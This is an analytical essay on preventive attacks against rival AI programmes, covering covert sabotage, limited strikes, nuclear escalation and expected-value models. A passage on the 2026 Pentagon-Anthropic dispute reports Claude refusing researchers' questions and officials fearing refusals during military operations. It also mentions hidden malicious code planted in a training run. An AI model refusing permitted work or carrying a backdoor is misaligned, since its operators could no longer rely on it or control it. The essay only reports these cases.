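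Threats do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. Suppose a secret attack would bring a gain of 3. If the victim has a 20 percent chance of identifying the attacker, it must threaten a punishment of 15 to offset that gain. If the chance is 50 percent, a punishment of 6 is enough, and the smaller threat is easier to believe. Mueller considers better ways of identifying attackers clearly desirable because they strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone who doesn't attack.

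But acts that are small or subtle enough to deny may achieve less. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop game in which cyberattacks by the side playing China disrupted American west coast ports for about three to five days, while railways and aviation kept running. A game about transport is weak evidence about AI, but the result resembles Stuxnet's limited effect on Iran's enrichment machines. An attacker that wanted a long delay would probably have to interfere repeatedly. If each act carried an independent 20 percent chance of exposure, five acts would carry a 67 percent chance of at least one exposure.

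Secrecy can reduce the retaliation an attacker faces, even when the victim knows who carried out the attack. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American officials knew but kept quiet, partly because they feared public pressure to widen the war. Israel did not officially acknowledge its 2007 raid on Syria for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to respond.

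Victims can also blame a rival for something it didn't do. If a data centre caught fire or a training run failed for ordinary reasons, a government that expected interference might still suspect sabotage. Mueller thinks the historical evidence strongly suggests that wars don't start by accident, because leaders still have to decide to fight. A false accusation would be most dangerous if leaders were already inclined to fight.

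### Limited overt force

A state using limited overt force openly strikes a few targets and tries to keep the conflict small. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, so retaliation would depend on what the American government chose to do. The public would also know about the attack, which would make it harder for the government to do nothing.

Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI programme might not deter an attack. Suppose the leading state has 10 units of AI capacity and the trailing state has 4. If the trailing state attacks and each destroys half of the other's capacity, the gap shrinks from 6 units to 3. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. The leading state would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on military bases, but its rival might doubt that it would take such a risk.

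India and Pakistan provide recent evidence of how nuclear powers behave at this level. On 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked sites in Pakistan that it linked to militants. Within days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and on 10 May they agreed to a ceasefire. They avoided open war, but the fighting spread well beyond the original targets.

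The conflict fits the stability-instability paradox. Nuclear weapons make a major war so dangerous that each side expects the other to avoid one, which can make a smaller attack seem safer. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy considers the paradox one of several Cold War ideas that are useful for thinking about AI and strategic stability.

### Open war

Open war could do the most damage to an AI programme because it would also hit the power plants, factories and trade that the programme needs. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Having many sites is therefore not enough to protect a country from a conventional attack. But China has much stronger defences than Iran, and it has nuclear weapons.

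A war with China could become nuclear even if neither side intended it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that China had about 600 operational warheads in 2024 and the United States about 3,700. CNAS (2025) warns that Chinese leaders might use nuclear weapons early in a war if they feared losing them to American strikes. Some Chinese missile systems can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an American attack on conventional forces could also threaten China's nuclear forces.

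Faster weapons add to this danger. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and decide how to respond. AI Frontiers argues that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten minutes. A government that detected such missiles heading for its data centres might not have time to work out what they carried.

Advanced AI would probably not remove the risk of nuclear retaliation. Fearon doubts that it could make a first strike reliable, and Delaney thinks that even a strike with speculative new weapons could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. On the table's scale, each extra percentage point of nuclear risk adds 10 units to the expected cost, twice the harm of a limited exchange.

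AI facilities could also come under attack in a war that began over something else. Mueller suggests that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States.

### Chips, trade and Taiwan

An attack on a rival's AI could also damage supplies that the attacker needs. According to CNAS (2025), the current route to more powerful AI depends on huge data centres full of specialised chips. No country makes these chips on its own. American companies design most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and chipmaking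 equipment.

Governments already use trade restrictions against their rivals. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on rare earth exports, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. A state that attacked its rival's AI programme should expect harsher restrictions of this kind, even if the rival didn't respond militarily.

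A war over Taiwan would be far more expensive. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that one would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. It expected output to fall by about 17 percent in China and 7 percent in the United States. Taiwan is the most obvious place for a conflict between the two countries to spread, though an attack on AI facilities wouldn't necessarily start a war there. If the chance that it did were only 2 percent, that would add $200 billion to the attack's expected cost for the world.

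The chip losses would be unequal. Suppose the leading state gets 80 percent of its AI chips from Taiwan and the trailing state gets 20 percent. If a war halved Taiwan's output, the leading state would lose 40 percent of its supply and the trailing state 10 percent. American export controls may therefore slow China's AI development and also reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped. In September 2026, American experts were still debating whether and how to restrict China's access to the best chips, according to CNAS (2026).

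China would still have strong economic reasons to avoid a war, even if its AI companies learned to manage without Taiwanese chips. But these reasons weaken as trade declines. China and the United States traded about $580 billion worth of goods in 2024, and much less in 2025 after both raised tariffs. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, it had already lost its supply of American oil, so it had little trade left to protect. Valuable trade doesn't guarantee peace either, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

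A trailing state that attacks could also lose the chance to learn from its rival. Suppose it can stay six months behind by copying the leading state's work, but would be 15 months behind without copying. An attack that set the leading state back six months and ended the copying would leave the attacker nine months behind instead of six.

The United States could face the same choice if China pulled ahead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials run an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Preparing for both makes sense, but using force could make theft harder by destroying useful material or causing China to tighten security.

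### Does restraint from war extend to smaller attacks?

In the main historical cases of restraint, governments decided against war or open military strikes. These cases are weaker evidence of what a government would do if it had an option with a lower expected cost. Suppose a rival's AI programme would do a government 20 units of harm, and that covert interference, limited force and open war would reduce this by 10, 50 and 90 percent. The expected gains would be 2, 10 and 18, while the expected costs in the table are 1.6, 19 and 150. Only covert interference would be worthwhile, and a historian who counted only wars would record this as a case of restraint.

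A government can reject preventive war and still take hostile action short of it, as the United States did in the early Cold War. Truman approved a policy that ruled out preventive war, but his government also sent agents into communist countries, including Albania, and organised an allied embargo on technology that might strengthen the Soviet armed forces. The agents achieved little, and their main purpose wasn't to stop the Soviet bomb.

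Iran is a closer parallel because its opponents used all three levels of action. Stuxnet came to light in 2010, and over the next decade attackers killed several nuclear scientists in operations widely blamed on Israel. Open strikes followed in June 2025, and by 2026 the United States was fighting a much larger war with Iran. The covert action may have delayed open conflict by giving governments an alternative. It may also have increased hostility and persuaded Iran's opponents that smaller measures would not work. We can't separate these effects. The parallel is also limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

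Governments don't always use the lower-risk options they have. Before China's 1964 nuclear test, American planners considered covert action and air strikes against its nuclear programme, but there is no evidence that the United States carried out either. The planners expected only a small shift in power, which gave them less reason to accept even a modest risk.

Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely is therefore narrower than a prediction that rivals would leave each other's AI programmes alone. The historical record supports their conclusion much better than it would support that prediction. The record could also be a poor guide to the risk of war if a series of smaller attacks led to one.

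### When AI looks like a matter of national survival

A victim may treat a lesser attack as war if it believes its AI industry is essential to its survival. AI Frontiers argues that policymakers tend to see falling behind in AI as a complete loss of strategic control. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy claims that AI "will decide the future". Leaders who believed this might treat damage to a few data centres as an attempt to defeat the whole country.

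Military use of data centres makes this reaction more likely. Retired US Air Force general David Deptula considers them critical to national security because they will connect missiles, aircraft, drones and space systems (Fortune, 2026). A government whose data centres were attacked might think its rival was trying to blind its armed forces before a larger attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that a significant non-nuclear attack on American civilian infrastructure could be grounds for nuclear retaliation.

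Public discussion of such attacks could also make a rival more suspicious. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) classifies the CNAS proposal as a potential hazard because using force against Chinese data centres could lead to escalation. The proposal was only for an exercise, but a Chinese official planning for the worst could easily take it more seriously than its author intended.

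Mueller thinks there must be some level of damage below which nuclear retaliation is very unlikely, but neither side can be sure what that level is. The victim's own leaders may not know until an attack happens.

The belief that AI decides a country's fate makes an attack more attractive, but also more dangerous for the attacker. Suppose the attacker expects its rival's AI to do it 200 units of harm instead of 20. Limited force that halved the harm would bring an expected gain of 100, far more than the expected loss of 19. But if the victim valued its AI just as highly, it might respond more violently. With a 50 percent chance of a limited exchange, a 40 percent chance of open war and a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the expected loss would rise to 123.5, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. The greatest danger comes from leaders who think a rival's AI threatens their own country's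 survival but assume the rival would treat an attack on that AI as a minor loss.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three strategies, which he calls protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. Protection reduces what an attacker can expect to gain, threats increase what it can expect to lose, and reassurance gives it less to fear if it doesn't attack.

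Protection has the advantage of not depending on a promise. A well-defended or duplicated data centre is harder to disable, whatever the attacker thinks of the other side's resolve. But Mueller also includes destroying a rival's weapons before it can use them, which would itself be a preventive attack with many of the same risks.

Threats may cost less, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. They work best at deterring large attacks, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. For smaller attacks, a government could announce exactly what it would punish, but its rival might then do everything just short of that. A vague threat avoids this problem but is easier to misunderstand. American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out several explicit threats in the past decade, which makes new ones harder to believe.

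Reassurance could include joint AI research or greater openness about each side's plans for its AI. Mueller thinks such measures work best if the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. Sharing an AI system, with access that either side could withdraw, would meet that condition better than a single gift of technology. He expects reassurance to be more promising with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

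These measures may work only in combination. In the example where the attacker fears 200 units of harm, limited force has an expected gain of 100 and a cost of 19. Protection that cut the attack's effect from 50 to 10 percent would reduce the gain to 20, still slightly more than the cost. Reassurance that halved the attacker's fear would reduce the gain to 50. Together they would reduce it to 10, which is less than the cost of attacking.

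They can also work against each other. Openness that reassures a rival may also show it what to attack, and weapons meant for retaliation may look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller favours measures that largely avoid these conflicts, such as making AI systems easier to restore after an attack.

Frelinger and Mueller build on this approach in their AGI Rideout strategy, which combines a more resilient AI industry with countermeasures against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A government could therefore start carrying it out without first settling when AGI will arrive or how powerful it will be.

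The countermeasures could restrain the United States as well as its rivals. If they led American leaders to expect 20 units of harm from a Chinese lead instead of 200, the expected gain from limited force would fall from 100 to 10, less than its cost of 19. But some countermeasures could alarm China. Better missile defences, for example, might protect American cities from new weapons but also make China less confident in its nuclear deterrent.

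Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, but gives reassurance a larger role. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind and prepare society for AI-related disruption. It would keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. China might find the American promise hard to trust, but exchanging promises would be a smaller concession than accepting permanent American superiority.

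Protection and reassurance together might still not stop covert interference. Suppose protection cut the interference's effect from 10 percent to 2 percent and reassurance halved the feared harm from 200 to 100. The expected gain would be 2 (2 percent of 100), still more than the expected cost of 1.6. To deter such interference, the victim would have to get better at identifying the attacker, or the attacker would have to take the small risk of a much larger war more seriously.

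## How the conditions combine, and which side would be tempted

However little an attack costs, a government gains nothing from it if the danger isn't real or if force can't remove it. A simple test brings these judgements together. Let q be the chance that the feared shift in power comes, s the chance that force would prevent it, L the loss the government would then avoid, and C the expected cost of attacking. An attack looks worthwhile when

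q·s·L > C.

The numbers in the table are invented, with a loss of 100 and a cost of 30.

| What leaders believe | q | s | Expected gain (q·s·L) | Is an attack worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is likely and force would probably work | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56 | Yes |
| Both are a little more likely than not | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | Yes |
| The danger is almost certain but force would probably fail | 0.95 | 0.3 | 28.5 | No |
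| Both are a little less likely than not | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16 | No |

One weak condition can cancel the others, so averaging the conditions would give the wrong answer. Leaders attack when they are moderately sure that the danger is real and that force would work, but hold back when they are almost certain of the danger and doubt that force would work.

Overconfidence compounds in this test too. If the leaders in the last row overestimated each of q, s and L by a quarter, their expected gain would rise from 16 to just over 31, and they would attack.

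Patell and Guest have a similar rule for when a threatened state will hold back, but they assume that an attack would certainly work. In this example, a state sure that force would work would attack if it saw more than a 30 percent chance of the shift. If force had only an even chance of working, the state would attack only if it saw more than a 60 percent chance. If force had less than a 30 percent chance of working, the state would not attack even if the shift were certain.

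The test leaves out the option of waiting for better information. A government that expects a timely warning may reasonably wait even when q·s·L is greater than C.

### What Burdette and Demelash found

Burdette and Demelash judge the risk of preventive attack by four variables, which Import AI quotes from their study:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- how effective different preventive strategies would be;
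- how much those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is.

The first corresponds roughly to q and L, the second to s, and the third to C. The fourth, which includes the possibility that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting, belongs in q because a rival's AI lead does a state serious harm only if the rival uses it against that state. For example, leaders might see an 80 percent chance that a rival will gain a decisive lead. If they are sure the rival would exploit that lead, q is 0.8, and with s at 0.7 the expected gain from attacking is 56. If they think the rival is as likely to leave them alone as to exploit its lead, q falls to 0.4 and the gain to 28, which is less than the cost of 30. A change in leaders' beliefs about the rival's intentions can therefore reverse the decision even if the technology stays the same.

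Measurement and confidence aren't separate variables in the study, but they affect how leaders judge all four.

Burdette and Demelash also describe the combination of beliefs that could lead leaders to start a war. Leaders would have to think that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, that the shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent the shift. They would also have to think they could avoid a general war that might destroy them anyway.

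A government could easily hold any one of these beliefs, but it is much less likely to hold all four. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of taking hold, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. They are not really independent, since someone who expects AGI to transform war may also expect its owner to dominate everyone else. But the last belief, that the enemy would respond mildly to an attack, is hard to combine with the others, because leaders should not expect a mild response from an enemy that is committed to their state's destruction and about to become dominant.

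Clark infers from the study that slow adoption of AI lowers the risk, because a trailing state would feel it had time to catch up. Like Frelinger and Mueller, Burdette and Demelash recommend making AI facilities more resilient so that attacks are less tempting.

Their two main conclusions are that war is improbable and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. These conclusions are compatible. If a trailing state had a 1 percent chance of starting a war and a leading state had a 3 percent chance, the leading state would be three times as likely to start one, but peace would still be far more likely than war.

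### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

The second conclusion is surprising at first, because a trailing state that fears domination has more to lose than a leading state that fears competition. Japan attacked in 1941 because it feared becoming helpless, while the United States held back after 1945 even though it expected to lose its atomic monopoly.

The four variables suggest an explanation. The table compares a state that is trailing before anyone has AGI with one that has AGI and sees a rival getting close to it. The entries are judgements and assume that both states have nuclear weapons.

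| Condition | Trailing state before a breakthrough | Leading state after a breakthrough | Which has more reason to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the shift | Has to rely on forecasts and partial intelligence | Knows what AGI can do, but not exactly how close its rival is | Leading state |
| Harm from holding back | Possible domination by its rival | Loss of its monopoly, perhaps followed by parity | Trailing state |
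| Chance that force works | Has to stop a large programme with weaker tools | May have much better cyberweapons, but its rival may steal or copy AGI | Probably the leading state |
| Expected cost | Retaliation by a stronger rival | Retaliation by a weaker rival that still has nuclear weapons | Leading state, if AI gives it real protection |
| Belief that conflict is coming | Strong if it expects its rival to exploit AGI | Strong if it expects its rival to use AGI for revenge or expansion | Neither clearly |

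The biggest difference may be in what leaders have seen. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They think this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war, although it also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. A government that already had AGI could not dismiss superintelligence so easily, because it would have watched its own system work and would know what a rival could do with one.

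A state with less to lose can still be more tempted to attack if it has better information and better tools. In an illustrative case, the trailing state has q = 0.3, s = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 30. Its expected gain from attacking is 9, far below the cost. The leading state has q = 0.7, s = 0.6, L = 50 and C = 20. It has half as much to lose, but its expected gain is 21, slightly more than the cost. If its AI didn't reduce the damage from retaliation, C would still be 30 and the leading state would hold back too.

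The argument that the leading state would be more dangerous therefore depends heavily on how AGI would change what that state would stand to lose in a war. If Fearon is right that AI would not overcome nuclear deterrence, a monopoly on AGI would not make it safe to attack China or the United States. A rival without nuclear weapons would be much more exposed to attack.

A leading state can also have a strong motive but lack the means, as the United States did in the late 1940s, when it had few atomic bombs. AGI might provide the means faster, at least in cyberspace, where the leading state would not have to build factories first.

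### How long the monopoly would last

A leading state has a window only if its monopoly will end. If its rival is ten years behind and falling further back, the leading state can wait, but if the rival is a few weeks behind, an attack may come too late. The temptation should be greatest between these extremes, when the leading state has time to use its advantage but expects to lose it soon.

This complicates Burdette and Demelash's finding that belief in durable first-mover advantages raises the risk. The belief clearly frightens a trailing state, which expects to stay behind. It might reassure a leading state, because a rival that reached AGI later would do less harm. But it would give the leading state a reason to attack if that state thought keeping its advantage required stopping everyone else from getting AGI.

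Patell and Guest include a similar fear in one version of their model, in which an aggressive state with a decisive advantage also loses something by leaving it unused, because its rival may build powerful AI and bring about an unstable competition. If that loss is larger than the losses from war, the aggressive state would prefer an early war to having the advantage and not using it. We can't tell from the model how common such states are, but it shows why a promise of restraint is hardest to keep when the state making it expects to be overtaken.

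A state that was sure to win might still decide that victory wasn't worth the losses. Delaney separates a decisive advantage, which lets a state achieve its aims against any rival, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no losses. He points out that a confrontation with China could divert resources from rapid American growth, reduce gains from trade and leave American cities at risk from any surviving nuclear weapons. These losses and risks would also discourage an attack meant only to preserve a monopoly.

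The trailing state has to consider these costs too, because they affect how likely its rival is to exploit AGI. If Chinese leaders expected a dominant United States to be too busy getting rich to overthrow them, they would have less reason to attack. Delaney doubts they would rely on this, since the United States has sometimes pursued regime change and governments will take large risks to protect their sovereignty.

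### Delaney's estimates

Delaney gives one of the few numerical estimates of what a trailing state would do. He assumes that the United States leads and asks whether China would stop it from developing superintelligence alone. His estimate has three steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power.
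2. There is a 60 percent chance that China would then take action that set American AI back by at least six months.
3. There is a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 percent. Delaney's first figure is fairly high because he expects Chinese leaders to pay much more attention to AI as its effects become visible. He doesn't put it higher partly because they may find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic, and because many influential people in China seem to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. On the second step, he thinks the strategic case for acting is strong but that a government might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin.

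Delaney's estimate looks much more alarming than Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, but the two are about different events. His second step counts any action that causes a six-month delay, including a cyberattack or hiring criminals to cut the cables to a data centre, as well as a missile strike. A state could therefore meet every condition in his estimate without starting a war, and he thinks more extreme actions are much less likely.

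The 25 percent is also the chance of one particular outcome, in which the United States gives way. His figures imply four outcomes altogether.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

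The risk of war is greatest in the last row, though even there the United States might keep developing AI at better-protected sites. If a quarter of those cases became open war, the chance of war by this route would be about 4 percent. That would fit the description "low in absolute terms", although few people would be comfortable with that chance of war between nuclear powers.

Delaney's second step combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to succeed. If China were 80 percent likely to try and had a 75 percent chance of causing the required delay, multiplying the two would give his 60 percent. With the first step included, the chance of an attempt would then be 56 percent. An unsuccessful attempt could still provoke retaliation, so Delaney's figures may leave out part of the danger.

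Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but he notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to respond forcefully. If China can partly predict the American response, it will act more often when the United States is going to back down. Suppose the United States would back down in 60 percent of cases, and China would act in 80 percent of those cases but only 30 percent of the others. China would still act 60 percent of the time overall, but the United States would back down after 80 percent of those actions. The chance that China acts and the United States backs down would rise from 25 to about 34 percent, and the chance of a confrontation would fall from 17 to about 8 percent.

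If Delaney's last figure already allows for this, his 25 percent needs no correction. But the example shows that good information about a rival's resolve can make sabotage more common and confrontation rarer. That information might not be good, since, as Delaney mentions, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and American leaders might mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

His estimate mainly covers attacks by a trailing state. If the leading state has more reason to attack, as Burdette and Demelash think, the total risk across the transition to advanced AI would be higher. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* also warns that the periods before and after AGI arrives could both be dangerous.

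### Clear evidence may come too late

Several of the conditions for an attack work against each other. As a rival's programme advances, the evidence of a shift grows stronger, but the programme becomes harder to stop. Leaders might put q at 0.2 and s at 0.8 early on, both at 0.5 later, and q at 0.9 and s at 0.1 near the end. With a loss of 100, the expected gain from attacking would be 16, then 25, then 9, always below the cost of 30.

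If s and q always add up to 1, their product is at most a quarter. An attack is then worthwhile only if the attacker's losses from it are less than a quarter of the loss it is meant to prevent. This may be one reason a window can close without a war even when the danger is real. On a related point, Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

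The two need not change at the same rate. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's best AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The danger would be greatest if this became clear while the rival still depended on a few exposed data centres, because an attack could still stop it. Leaders might then put q and s at 0.6 each, which would raise the gain from attacking to 36.

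Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. American aircraft had photographed the missile sites while they were still under construction, so President Kennedy had strong evidence and time to act. Even then he chose a naval blockade instead of an air strike. Photographs are unlikely to reveal an AI programme so clearly, and neither China nor the United States could easily blockade the other's computers.

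### Secrecy and fear

Secrecy makes a lead harder to see and harder to attack. If a rival could observe a programme clearly, it might put q at 0.8 and s at 0.6, and so expect a gain of 48 from attacking. If the leading state hid its progress and its most important facilities, the rival might put q at 0.4 and s at 0.3, and expect a gain of only 12. Even a rival that assumed the worst and kept q at 0.8 would expect a gain of 24, still less than 30.

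But this protection lasts only as long as the secret does. If a spy found out where the facilities were, s could return to 0.6 overnight, and a government that had been holding back might attack before the leading state moved them. Secrecy also keeps the leading state from reassuring others, because it can't show that it is using its AI with restraint while denying that the AI exists. And if the rival had a way to interfere that cost 10 instead of 30 and was just as likely to work, it would have reason to use it even against the hidden programme.

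A government that fears a rival's AI more sees more to gain from attacking, but it also expects a stronger response, because the rival probably values its own AI just as highly. The test can include this by setting the harm from attacking at 10 plus a fifth of the feared loss. With a feared loss of 100, the harm is 30, as before.

Leaders who put q at 0.8 and s at 0.7 then attack whenever the feared loss is more than about 28. Greater fear makes them more willing to attack, because each extra unit of feared loss adds 0.56 to the gain and only 0.2 to the cost. Leaders who put both q and s at 0.4 never attack, because each extra unit adds only 0.16 to the gain, which is less than it adds to the cost. Higher stakes make them more cautious. Warnings about the power of AI may therefore make confident leaders more willing to attack and doubtful leaders less willing.

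Before a breakthrough, protecting data centres restrains a trailing state by making an attack less likely to work. After a breakthrough, it could make the leading state less cautious, because that state would expect to lose less if its rival retaliated. For example, a leading state that expected to gain 21 from attacking would hold back if it expected to lose 30, but would attack if protection reduced the expected loss to 20. It would still have to fear nuclear retaliation against its cities, which protecting data centres would not prevent.

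A war that began for another reason would weaken this restraint. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish to China if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Many of the losses from war would then be unavoidable, and only the extra risk of escalation would count against attacking AI facilities. If this reduced C from 30 to 10, leaders with an expected gain of 16 would attack, even though neither country's AI had changed. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would itself make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

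### When each side expects the other to attack

Each state's temptation also depends on what it expects the other to do. A trailing state may have a further reason to act first if it expects its rival to be tempted to attack after a breakthrough. In the test, a trailing state with q = 0.4, s = 0.6 and L = 100 has an expected gain of 24 and holds back if attacking costs 30. If it then concludes that its rival would use an AGI monopoly to attack the trailing state's programme, q might rise to 0.6, which would raise the expected gain to 36 and lead it to attack.

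*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) uses game theory to study this kind of interaction between the United States and China. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from cooperating, which produces the most economic growth, but each does better by being hostile whatever the other does, so in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

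In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 10 if both cooperate. If only one sabotages, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. If both sabotage, each gets 4. Sabotage is the better choice whether the other country cooperates (12 instead of 10) or sabotages (4 instead of 2). Both therefore sabotage and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by cooperating.

Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is unexpected because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other later. One possible explanation is that a rival has little reason to fear punishment next year if it expects to have a decisive weapon by then.

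Root finds that the incentive to sabotage can disappear when he includes risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control of AI. In the example, suppose each country that chooses sabotage adds 3 units of harm to both, perhaps because hostility leads developers to take less care. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 9 instead of the 10 it would get by cooperating. If its rival sabotages, it gets −2 by doing the same and −1 by cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases.

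This works only if both governments believe in the shared danger and think hostility increases it. A government that feared losing control of AI but thought only its rival was careless could see the rival's programme as a threat to everyone, which would give it another reason to attack. Delaney includes the fear of losing control in his first step, since a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower China just as the United States could.

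Root's models also treat sabotage as a general policy, so they can't show how often it would lead to war. But they suggest that looking at each state separately could underestimate the risk. Two governments that would both hold back if they felt safe from attack might still sabotage each other because each was convinced the other would.

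## When the lead belongs to companies

The players in Root's models are two governments, but in the United States companies build and own the leading AI models. Window theory assumes that the state owns the power that is shifting. German leaders who feared the Russian army in 1914 could assume that the Russian government commanded it. If an American company built AGI, the American government would still have to gain control of it.

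Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker. He considers this somewhat accurate for China and a simplification for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. He expects the American government to take a more active role if China starts attacking AI projects. But China would have to decide whether to attack before seeing what the government did, so it would have to guess how much of a company's lead the government could use.

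### What a rival has to fear from a company

Mueller suggests, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that Beijing might doubt Washington's ability to control a private company's AGI. If so, it should expect to gain less from attacking. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60 percent chance that an American company will gain a decisive lead and a 60 percent chance that force would prevent it. They expect to lose 100 if the American government uses the lead against them, and 30 from carrying out an attack. If they are sure the government could use the lead, attacking would reduce their expected loss from it by 36, more than the 30 they would lose by attacking, so an attack looks worthwhile. If they think the government has only a 60 percent chance of controlling the company's AGI, the reduction falls to about 22, and they hold back.

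This assumes that a lead outside government control would not harm China, which is doubtful. The company might sell its AI to China's enemies or lose control of it. In this example, an attack would look worthwhile again if Chinese leaders expected to lose more than about 58 from such a lead.

Mueller claims only that Beijing might have these doubts. The conclusion that they would restrain China is an inference, which depends on what Chinese leaders think an American company would do with AGI if the US government could not direct it.

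### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 gives some evidence of how far the American government can direct an AI company. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop contractors from using the company's products. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it did so because Anthropic insisted on contractual limits to the government's use of its models and spoke publicly about its concerns.

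The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, partly because it found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the first designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law behind the second covers that risk from "any person". The appeals court also disagreed about the motive, concluding that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

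Officials feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They pointed to one agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

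A government may therefore have a copy of a powerful model and still not trust it. Delaney suggests that a rival could exploit this distrust. For example, China might hide malicious code in an American training run, or only claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use the model for sensitive military work. A false claim would require almost no resources and would destroy no property.

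Chinese analysts could draw opposite conclusions from the dispute. The US government had the power to make its contractors stop using Claude, but it did not get Anthropic to accept its terms, and the Pentagon gave up some of the strongest models available. However, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government may now have a tool against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Another company might give in before the government used that tool.

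The government's threat to exclude an AI company works only while it has other suppliers. The Pentagon could replace Claude with a competitor's model, but if one company alone had AGI, excluding that company would mean giving up the lead. The government would then have to offer the company better terms or compel it by law.

### Contracts, compulsion and takeover

A contract can turn a company's model into a national capability quickly if the company already has cleared staff and secure government systems to run it on. Changing suppliers takes longer. The Pentagon decided against Anthropic on 3 March and set a 30 September deadline for ending all activities involving the company. A delay of nearly seven months could use up most of a short lead.

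The government could also compel a company to help. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders ahead of others. It works best for goods a company already makes. It is much less clear that the president could use it to make a company retrain a model or drop its limits on military use.

A takeover would be faster in theory. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Officials could seize an AI company's computers and model files within a day, but its researchers could resign. If a company was nine months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and a takeover halved its rate of progress for a year, its lead would shrink to three months.

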